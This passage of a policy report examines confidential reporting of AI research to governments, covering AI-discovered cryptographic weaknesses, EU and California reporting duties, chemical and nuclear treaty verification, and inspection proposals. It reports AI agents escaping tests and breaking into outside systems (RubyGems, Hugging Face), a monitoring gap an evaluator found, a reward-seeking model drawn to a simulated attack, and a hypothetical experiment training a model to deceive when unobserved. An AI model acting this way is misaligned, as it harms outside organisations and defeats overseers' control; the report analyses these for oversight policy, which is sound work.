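No published law or agreement required the companies to report what they had found. Their unpublished testing agreements might have required it, but the statement doesn't mention them. The companies reported because of a discovery rather than a planned release, so officials heard about the weaknesses while the models were still private. The American memoranda of 2024 apparently gave access only to models that a company meant to release. But reporting discoveries depends on a company recognising a dangerous result and admitting to it, and outsiders might never notice if the company kept quiet.

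It is not public whether the companies handed over full proofs, working code or only a description. Someone must have seen enough to judge the discovery valid, probably more than a summary. The statement does not mention giving officials the models themselves.

It is also unclear whether NIST has seen the findings. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks this refers to the published lattice papers. NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards. If it has not seen the private findings, it is setting that timetable without the most important evidence.

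American officials used the information to warn operators and to influence what the companies published. No public rule prevents the NSA from also using it to read foreign communications. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, and argues that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws is tilted towards secrecy. The warning is some evidence against this, because it encourages the NSA's targets to stop using the weak methods. But targets that are slow to switch will remain exposed, and the NSA may know which ones to look for.

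### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check very little because everyone involved had agreed to keep the details secret. Two companies reached their findings separately, and a second government confirmed that the discovery was valid, which is fairly good corroboration. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which works closely with the NSA, and the NCSC depended on its American partner for the information.

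*Some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post, explains that a full attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify because the researchers can share their code and anyone can confirm that it recovers secret keys. The post adds that subtler improvements are harder to check, and that even a computer-checked proof needs experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

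A company with a practical attack could demonstrate it without publishing the method, for example by recovering a key that a sceptic had generated. The joint statement includes no such demonstration. One may not be possible, because a weakness can greatly reduce the computation an attack requires and still leave the attack impractical. In that case the best evidence would be the mathematics, which the companies are keeping secret.

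Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That was true of the public evidence, but it would have looked the same if the findings had been much worse, so this early reassurance was less comforting than it sounded.

### Guesswork and the market reaction

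People who knew the details could not discuss them, so others guessed. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advised people to assume the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods that protect today's web traffic. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian believes experts who broke their silence risked losing access to information about the most important event of their careers.

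The official advice may have revealed part of the secret. The NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites commonly use, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the list of methods that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed, while RSA might still serve as a stopgap. If he is right, the name of the weak method stayed secret for about a day after the warning. The security writer Bruce Schneier then reported hearing from a reliable source that one 256-bit curve, P-256, was broken, though cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

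The price of bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove who owns a coin, fell sharply after the announcements of 2 December. Tsai notes that the next day the owners of four wallets untouched since the network's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to more secure addresses. When the companies published their statement on 5 December, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but it lost the gain by mid-afternoon, The Rupture Brief reported. The statement did not reveal whether the weaknesses affected bitcoin. Anyone briefed before the first announcement therefore had information worth a great deal to a trader, although there is no public evidence that anyone traded on it.

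Partial disclosure also had benefits. Eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster switch, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Google and Mozilla sped up their plans. Because the replacement standards already existed, defenders could start work without knowing exactly what was wrong.

They could not easily tell how fast to go or what to replace first. Soghoian fears that a rushed upgrade would cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline. The NCSC, which had been briefed, kept its existing deadline of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, while the two AI companies plan to finish by mid-2027. The companies may be moving faster only because their secrets are more attractive to attackers, but a hospital manager cannot tell which timetable is a better guide.

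A fuller statement could have named the algorithms and roughly estimated the resources an attack would need, while leaving out the method. That would have helped defenders set priorities, but it would also have shown rival mathematicians where to look. The argument for withholding the names weakened once experts published a plausible guess. Soghoian suggested that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST speaking publicly for the government. That would at least let someone correct wrong guesses.

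### Whether to pause the research

The public learned from journalists, not from the companies' statement, that the NSA had asked the companies to stop. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) traces the story from The Information's report about OpenAI to The New York Times and then Reuters, which added that Google had also paused in November. The NSA is considering further restrictions, including security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at significant findings and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not determine whether these would become formal requirements.

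Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results. There is also a practical case for pausing the research. A thief can use a new attack immediately, but defenders need years to replace old encryption. A pause would limit the number of new discoveries that somebody could leak during those years.

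Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued that week for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can count on discoveries staying within one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry figures and independent experts also said controls would harm national security.

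How much a pause achieves depends largely on how far ahead the American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. If those estimates are right, a long pause would mainly give other countries time to catch up. There is a better case for a short pause that gives officials time to warn operators and decide who may see the findings.

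A pause on all cryptography research would also stop researchers from testing the new encryption standards. As Anthropic and OpenAI point out, people trust encryption that has survived repeated attempts to break it. The new standards need that testing now, before the whole internet depends on them. It would make more sense to restrict work that turns known weaknesses in old methods into practical attacks, and to let researchers keep attacking the replacements. This boundary would be hard to enforce, since both kinds of work may use the same models and mathematics.

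The proposed rules could also discourage foreign researchers from reporting findings to the US government. One of Reuters' sources warned that some non-American cryptographers might have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. A researcher who expected that would have good reason to publish first or to report the result to another government.

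## Confidential reporting required by law and treaty

The cryptography disclosures appear to have been voluntary, but some laws require AI developers to report confidentially. None of these laws covers all the research that an agreement limiting AI development might exempt. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model, because it has required states to report some of their most dangerous permitted research since 1997.

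### The Defense Production Act rule

In October 2023 Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defence. Three months later the administration was ready to start applying the order's reporting requirement (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*).

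The requirement covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. According to Belfield, companies also had to report large data centres and large foreign cloud-computing jobs. Developers therefore had to start reporting before a model was finished, whereas the American memoranda of 2024 apparently gave access only to finished models.

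The Defense Production Act also bars officials from publishing information that a company hands over and asks to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year. Executive Order 14409 of 2026 has no comparable penalty.

The tests were the weak point. Boak noted that developers did not yet have to meet a common standard, so a reassuring result could have come from an easy test.

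In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regulations that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not completed them when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The reporting duty had lasted about a year, and because it rested on an executive order, a new president could end it without Congress. It proved less durable than the voluntary memoranda that Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, which survived the change of government.

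### What developers owe the EU's AI Office

The European Union's AI Act is legislation, which makes it harder to undo. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

A voluntary code of practice sets out the details, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model they bring to market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes two requirements for these reports that bear directly on research. The developer must explain how it has used the model, including to build or evaluate other models, and must outline the techniques it plans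 to use to improve the model over the next six months.

A reviewer would need that kind of information to recognise capability research presented as safety work. No published American or British agreement with a developer calls for anything as specific. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) says the code also requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators.

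The Act is also clearer than the American agreements about what officials may do with the material. *Article 78*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and lets them request only data that is "strictly necessary" for their work. They must secure the data and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate secrecy. The article does not require the developer's consent, so Europe already has a legal basis for sharing a company's secrets abroad without it.

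The Commission has been able to enforce these duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information and access to models, order a model off the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. Its staff is small for this task. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models.

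The Commission first used the new powers after the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). A recipient relying on voluntary disclosure could only have asked again. By early December, the Office was still assessing the companies' replies and preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

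A legal duty to report still depends on the company recognising that it applies. In May 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and OpenAI filed no formal incident report. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) says the EU AI Act required one, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* points out that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's later break-in at Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies in practice still decide how, when and what to report.

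### The EU's research exemption

The larger dispute is whether the Act covers research at all. It does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The July 2026 amendments kept this clause, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A second exemption covers research and testing on a product before its release. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 25* explains that the law should respect freedom of science and not undermine research.

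Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considered it a stretch to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test. An unnamed Commission official partly agreed, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing but that the Act applied once a model escaped and affected the EU market.

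The Commission's answer to Soares sounds broader. It said that a developer's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model's retirement. The two answers may be compatible. The Act can require a company that sells a model to have managed the risks properly while training it, but that does not mean the Act covers a model the company never sells. Pistillo warns against confusing these two questions.

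Pistillo's own reading falls between Scannell's and the broadest one. On this reading, the Act generally covers a model once the company deploys it internally, unless the company built it and uses it solely for scientific research. The Act does not cover research and testing before deployment. This seems a sensible way to reconcile the clauses, but no court has settled the question. It would also leave a gap, since a laboratory could describe a powerful internal model as purely a research tool, and an agreement limiting AI development would most need information about such models.

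### California's summaries of internal risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, avoids that argument by naming internal use. Pistillo quotes its requirement that large developers assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. The act applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have yearly revenues above $500 million.

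Such a company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of these internal risks, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million.

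This is the American law that comes closest to requiring confidential reports on unreleased models, and it applies even if no release is planned. But the state receives only a summary of the company's own assessment, and the statute gives the office no power to test the model. The office is better known for handling fires and earthquakes, and may struggle to notice what a summary leaves out. The incident reports will at least contribute to anonymised annual reports from 2027.

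SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Three weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but a court ruling or an act of Congress could displace one. Other states have continued to legislate. Charnock and colleagues report that SB 315, a 2026 Illinois measure, requires a yearly independent audit. An auditor could catch a misleading summary that California's office would have to accept.

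### How the chemical treaty permits research

The EU exempts scientific research from its entire AI law, including its reporting requirements. The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, by contrast, bans chemical weapons but allows some work with the same poisons, and requires states to report most of that work. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), to which nearly every country belongs, checks the reports.

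The permission exists because scientists cannot be sure that a gas mask or an antidote works against a nerve agent unless they have some of the agent to test it on. AI evaluators make a similar case for access to models with their safeguards removed.

The strictest rules apply to the chemicals on Schedule 1, such as sarin, mustard gas and ricin, which have few or no peaceful uses. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, allows a state to have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in types and amounts that those purposes justify. A state may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Within those limits, the rules depend on where the work happens.

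| Where production happens | Permitted purposes | Yearly production limit | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | All four | Within the national limit of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each | Yes, above 100 g |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g each | No |

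The treaty also limits the equipment at the single small-scale facility. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the total volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres. The production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These rules make it hard to turn the facility into a weapons factory, and inspectors can check compliance by examining the equipment.

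The exemption for small laboratories spares universities and hospitals much paperwork. It also leaves a gap in reporting, because 100 grams of a nerve agent could kill many people and the treaty does not cap the number of exempt laboratories. The drafters evidently accepted this risk to concentrate on quantities large enough for military use.

Negotiators can update the list, but slowly. After the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok nerve agent, members agreed to add that family of chemicals. The change took effect in June 2020, more than two years after the attack. That January, OPCW (2020) had explained how the existing duties to declare would apply to the additions. Novichok weapons were already illegal before the change, since the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited purpose, listed or not.

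### Declarations and inspections

A state must provide the exact location and a detailed technical description of a new facility at least 180 days before it begins operating. The state must give the same notice of any planned change to what it has described. It then makes two declarations each year, one forecasting the coming year's production and its purposes, and the other accounting for the year just ended.

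Inspectors can use the yearly accounts to work out how much of an agent a facility should have. If it starts the year with 3 kg, makes 5 kg, uses 6 kg in experiments and ships out 1 kg, it should have 1 kg left, and it would need to explain any other amount in the storeroom. Shipments can go only to other members, which may not pass them on, and both governments must normally notify the OPCW 30 days in advance.

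Inspectors visit the declared facilities and can install monitoring instruments. At the single small-scale facility, they check that the state has declared its quantities correctly and kept within one tonne. At the other declared facilities, they must also confirm that nobody has diverted the chemicals and that the quantities fit the stated purpose. Inspectors usually check the purpose by judging whether the amounts make sense for it.

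The system works best on activity that a state admits to. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a stockpile, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin in 2017. Home governments can also obstruct disclosure. The 1998 law implementing the treaty in the United States lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and the Senate ruled out sending samples abroad for analysis. A legal duty to disclose therefore does not remove the problem Britain faced in 2026, when the US government reportedly asked American developers to withhold their models.

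### Managed access

States would not have accepted inspections that exposed all their military and commercial secrets. OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* therefore allows a state to point out equipment, documents or areas that are sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Inspectors must work as unobtrusively as their task permits, and they may not record unrelated information they happen to see. The state must still demonstrate that it is complying.

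The rules let hosts protect the most information during challenge inspections, which any member can request at a site it suspects. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It can also ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of searching them all. A host that refuses full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

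Governments have practised these procedures, but no member requested a real challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Routine visits show that managed access works with a cooperative host, but nobody knows how well it would work with a government that had something to hide.

### Who may see the secrets

The OPCW sorts confidential material into three classes by the harm disclosure could cause. The examples below come from its confidentiality policy, OPCW (2017).

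| Class | Harm from disclosure | Typical material |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some | General reports on inspections |
| Protected | Substantial | Unpublished details of production processes |
| Highly Protected | Serious | Samples, process diagrams, customer lists |

A state that supplies information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) chooses its classification, and the OPCW cannot lower it without that state's written consent. Inspectors usually leave the most sensitive papers locked up at the site. Even when a state's declarations are highly classified and withheld from the public, the OPCW can pass them to other members, including rival governments, because they need them to judge whether that state is complying.

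Staff may not reveal what they learn to anyone unauthorised, including their own governments, even after they leave. Each signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends. A state gets 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance to see confidential information about it.

If a state alleges a leak, the OPCW's director-general must investigate. The OPCW's confidentiality policy treats misusing information for private gain as a breach, which would cover an official who traded on a secret like the cryptographic findings of December 2026. Penalties range from workplace discipline to the loss of diplomatic immunity, after which a member state can prosecute.

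Disputes between a state and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to a Confidentiality Commission. It has 20 members, four from each of five world regions, who serve as individuals and must stay out of cases where they have a conflict of interest. The commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, can recommend a non-binding solution. It can issue a binding decision only in a dispute between two states, and only if both agree in advance.

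This would give an AI developer limited reassurance. A company cannot bring a case itself and must rely on its government to complain. The treaty also exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret might receive no compensation even if the person responsible were punished.

### How nuclear inspectors protect states' secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, also protects those states' secrets. Its standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, limits the agency to the minimum information it needs and lets a state keep especially sensitive design documents on its own premises, where inspectors can read them. A state can also reject a proposed inspector. The Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that many states have accepted since 1997, provides for managed access,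 which lets a state restrict what inspectors see in order to protect sensitive information.

The protocol also requires states to report the location and a general description of certain research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if the work uses no nuclear material. This is a useful precedent for AI because the duty to report depends on the subject of the research rather than the quantity of material. Unlike the OPCW, the IAEA generally keeps one state's declarations from other states, which protects secrets better but requires states to trust the agency's conclusions.

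### What carries over to AI research

The chemical treaty's basic arrangement would suit an agreement limiting AI development. A laboratory could do otherwise forbidden work if it declared the work in advance, stayed within set limits and allowed its compliance to be checked. Such declarations are feasible because the EU's code already calls for developers to outline the techniques they plan to use over six months. The treaty's 180-day notice period would be too long for many AI experiments, but a laboratory could reasonably give that much notice of a new site or a very large training run.

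On-site inspection is feasible too. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not run the model involved, which shows how a host's restrictions can weaken an inspection. Charnock and colleagues warn that inspectors working inside a company will come across secrets. They suggest supervising inspectors, limiting what they take away and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

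Quantity is a much poorer guide to risk in AI than in chemistry, where 50 grams of sarin is too little to arm an army. Inspectors can estimate how much computing power a laboratory has used, which is the closest equivalent to weighing a chemical. But an experiment on only a few chips can produce a training method that makes later models cheaper to train. An AI rule that copied the exemption for small laboratories would therefore exempt some of the research that most needs review.

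Accounting for stocks also fails with AI models. Experiments use up a nerve agent, and theft leaves less in the storeroom, but a laboratory still has the whole model after running it a million times or after a thief copies the weights. An inspector who found exactly the declared number of models would learn nothing about how many copies existed elsewhere.

Managed access is harder to apply to AI research because the secret method may itself be the evidence. A chemical company can cover its machinery and still let inspectors test a sample, since the evidence of a banned agent is usually separate from the secret process. But an inspector has to understand a "safety" technique to judge whether it also makes models more capable, so hiding the code that shows how it works would defeat the purpose of the visit.

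Sharing declarations with every member would also be riskier for AI than for chemical weapons. The chemical treaty requires states to declare some of their production methods, but chemists have known how to make sarin since the 1930s. A declaration of a new AI training method could teach rivals something they did not know. The contrast is not absolute, since adding the Novichok agents to the treaty's public list meant describing their chemical structures. Using a stolen AI method would also require chips, so controls on chips would limit the damage, though less so if the method's whole advantage was that it needed fewer of them.

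It helps that AI secrets age quickly. A five-year secrecy agreement would outlast the value of many training methods, because other researchers would have discovered or surpassed them by then. But a leak before then would be hard to detect. The OPCW investigates when a state complains or there is some sign of a breach, but a laboratory may never notice that its method has leaked, because it still has the method. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from limiting who sees the method.

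## What an international channel for exempt research would need

In 2026 governments and AI companies called for international oversight of AI, mostly without explaining how it would work. In May OpenAI backed a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman proposed an international forum in July, but SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that enforcement remained an open question because outsiders can see little of what happens in the data centres where companies train their models. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

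A confidential channel for exempt research would need much more detailed rules than these. Researchers have already drafted some, mostly for other purposes.

### What the draft treaty would require

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest. Before any training run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to give the treaty's technical body the code, the training data and an estimate of the computation. The body's staff could read this material at the laboratory under supervision, with a log of what they opened, but inspectors could not take data or storage devices away. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. During training, the technical body could ask for copies of the model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

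Under the draft, a safety evaluation above the 10²⁴ limit would need a special exception. The head of the technical body would decide whether the activity was safe, and either the United States or China could veto the decision without giving a reason. The veto protects each country against a sham exemption for the other, but it also lets each country block its rival's legitimate research, perhaps to gain an advantage in an unrelated negotiation.

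The draft suggests that auditors from both countries work inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from banned research. Inspectors could also interview researchers while an official from the researchers' own country watches. Each government would set up a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. A rule like that would have suited the cryptographic findings of December 2026.

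The draft is less clear about who may see the results. Under one article, the technical body must pass all its information to Washington and Beijing. Under another, it may give governments only a summary of its tests on a model, and they may not access models they did not train. The two articles may be compatible if the protection covers a model's weights but not the code, data and reports. For exempt research, that would often protect the wrong thing, because a new training method in the code could be worth more to a rival than one finished model.

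### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, studied 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times the two-party rate. Two countries can manage mutual visits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be much harder to organise, and a government can more easily dismiss an accusation from a rival than a finding by a neutral office.

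These figures don't measure how well governments' choices worked, but they still support the conclusion of Andersson Sundén and colleagues that a treaty with many members would need its own inspectorate. Their proposed inspectorate, modelled on the OPCW, would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation, which governments have been reluctant to do when the suspect has a powerful ally. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prevent an inspection of its own laboratories.

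Staffing would be difficult because inspectors at the existing nuclear and chemical agencies earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. An inspector who had read several laboratories' unpublished methods would be worth even more to a competitor.

Others would start smaller. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend in *Who Watches?* that governments first oversee their own laboratories while they prepare an international inspectorate. Belfield set out a similar path in 2024. The AI institutes would begin with tests, then strengthen their network, agree on safeguards at international summits, start to monitor compliance and finally try out inspections of data centres. Countries that refused to take part would lose access to the most advanced chips. Belfield warned that the whole process could take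 years or decades. The institutes have taken the first two steps, though without China, and the remaining steps would take too long for a government that wanted a slowdown next year.

### Assessors inside the laboratory

People often discuss the reason for an experiment in meetings and internal messages, so an inspector who visits occasionally may miss it. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators have much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. For example, during METR's three-week trial at Anthropic, its evaluator found that changing a single software setting could cause the company's monitoring to miss an agent's activity. Someone who did not know Anthropic's internal systems would probably have missed this problem.

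Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could black out sensitive information but not criticism, and the assessors would take serious unresolved problems to its board and, if that failed, to a government. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed their companies to such assessments, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis, but these commitments are so far voluntary. Charnock and colleagues are mainly concerned with the risks of internal AI agents, but they suggest that assessors could also check whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace of development.

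The continuous presence of assessors also creates legal risks. A court can order an assessor to hand over records, much as one ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for close scrutiny might therefore create evidence against itself, while a more secretive competitor would not. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring every developer to accept assessors and limiting how courts may use their notes.

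Brundage and colleagues propose rules to keep assessors honest. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties, companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body would supervise the auditors. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when its assumptions stopped being true. Likewise, an exemption should lapse if the laboratory changes the approved experiment partway through.

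AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading laboratories and could read, but not change, their messages, code, work logs and records of computing use. It mainly argues that this requires only political will, not new technology. It also argues that the laboratories would lose little secrecy, because their secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, insiders recruited by spies, and hackers. That is probably true of many commercial secrets, but a rival that steals fragments over several years is still worse off than one that can read the whole archive. Some exempt research would also be dangerous in the hands of people who have no spies.

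Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) proposes a less intrusive approach. Developers would report confidentially to the US government every quarter on how far they had automated AI research and how well people were overseeing it, and would report any material change within four business days. They would have to report even if they had no release planned, which makes the proposal a useful model for exempt research. But only one government would receive the reports, and unless somebody checked them, companies would decide what they contained.

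### Checking without taking a copy

Some technical methods could let an outsider check a fact without receiving the confidential information behind it. In March 2026 the US institute agreed to research such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the model, the data or the test questions must remain secret. OpenMined's PySyft software lets researchers analyse private information without seeing or copying it, as Collins explains in *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* (2026).

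For instance, a reviewer might want to know how many of a laboratory's training examples teach a model to write code. The reviewer could send the laboratory a program that counts them. The laboratory could check that the program does nothing else, run it on its own machines, and return only the total, so the examples would stay private.

This is promising for narrow questions, but the reviewer would still need proof that the laboratory had run the program on its real training data. The method also works poorly when the reviewer doesn't yet know what to ask. An expert reading the code might notice a shortcut that makes training cheaper, whereas a counting program would find only what its author had thought to look for. NIST expects the project to lead to voluntary standards, which might help people measure things such as workplace productivity, rather than to a system for inspecting a rival's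 laboratory.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes further limits. Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer where a test can run privately, need everyone involved to be online at once, and privacy tools in general handle very large computations poorly. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out parts of its design. The paper also reports that the British institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, and better software would not have given it more time.

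*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) analyses more than twenty ways to check large-scale AI work, including sensors that measure how much computation chips do, but warns that some checks would miss uses that are not public, such as unsafe research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates secret internal systems as harder to monitor than released ones. It also rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as highly feasible, and estimates that governments could set them up within a year. Chip sensors can show that a large experiment took place, but the people who worked on it are more likely to reveal what it was for.

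### A worked example: the deceptive model

Suppose governments have adopted the 10²⁴ FLOP limit. A laboratory wants to know whether standard safety training removes a harmful trait or only trains a model to hide it. It plans to train a model to deceive its operators whenever its inputs suggest that nobody is watching, apply the usual safety training, and then test whether the deception remains. The training run would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, because the researchers think a smaller model would be too poor at deception. They never intend to release the model.

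The laboratory and the numbers are invented, but the problem is real. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model's bad behaviour survived standard safety training. They also describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that seeks reward. Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe problems in it, although it was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the attack on Hugging Face. Researchers can learn a lot from a model with a known flaw because they can check which tests find it.

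The public terms of today's testing agreements depend on a planned release, so they would not require the laboratory to tell governments about this experiment. The unpublished texts may go further, since NIST described its 2026 agreements as also covering "other research". Google DeepMind chooses what to share under its memorandum with Britain. California might receive a summary of the company's own risk assessment.

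| Question | Today's testing agreements | What a channel would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Developers that volunteer | Every laboratory able to exceed the limit, and its government |
| What triggers disclosure? | A planned release | A plan to exceed the limit, and any later change to it |
| What does the developer hand over? | Nothing | The purpose, code, data, computing budget and plans for the weights |
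| Who sees it? | Nobody outside | A small review team, with a summary for other governments |
| What may the recipient do? | Nothing, since it has no information | Approve, set conditions, pause or refuse |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing | That the exemption exists, how large it is and how it ended |

The duty to disclose would have to bind governments as well as laboratories, because a home government can stop a willing developer from sharing, as the dispute over British access showed. The duty would also have to apply before training began, because a laboratory that reported to reviewers only at the end would already have a model three times over the limit.

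The reviewers would then need the expertise to judge whether the experiment had to be so large. They might ask for results from smaller models first. The larger run might add little if deception already survived safety training in a model a tenth of the size, but the laboratory would have a much better case if the effect appeared only as models grew.

A careful scientist would also want a second model of the same size without the harmful trait, for comparison. That model would be a powerful general-purpose AI above the limit, which is exactly what the agreement was meant to prevent, yet the laboratory would have a good scientific reason to build it. Even without a comparison model, if the safety training worked, the laboratory would own an unusually capable model that no longer deceived anyone. An honest laboratory and a cheating one could therefore follow the same plan and end up with the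 same weights.

The reviewers could handle this by approving the research but controlling the model it produces. They might require the laboratory to use an older model for comparison. They could also require the weights to stay in a monitored building without an internet connection, which would also be sensible for a model built to misbehave when unobserved. The laboratory would have to delete the weights by an agreed date. Because deletion is hard to prove, the controls would have to start on the first day of training.

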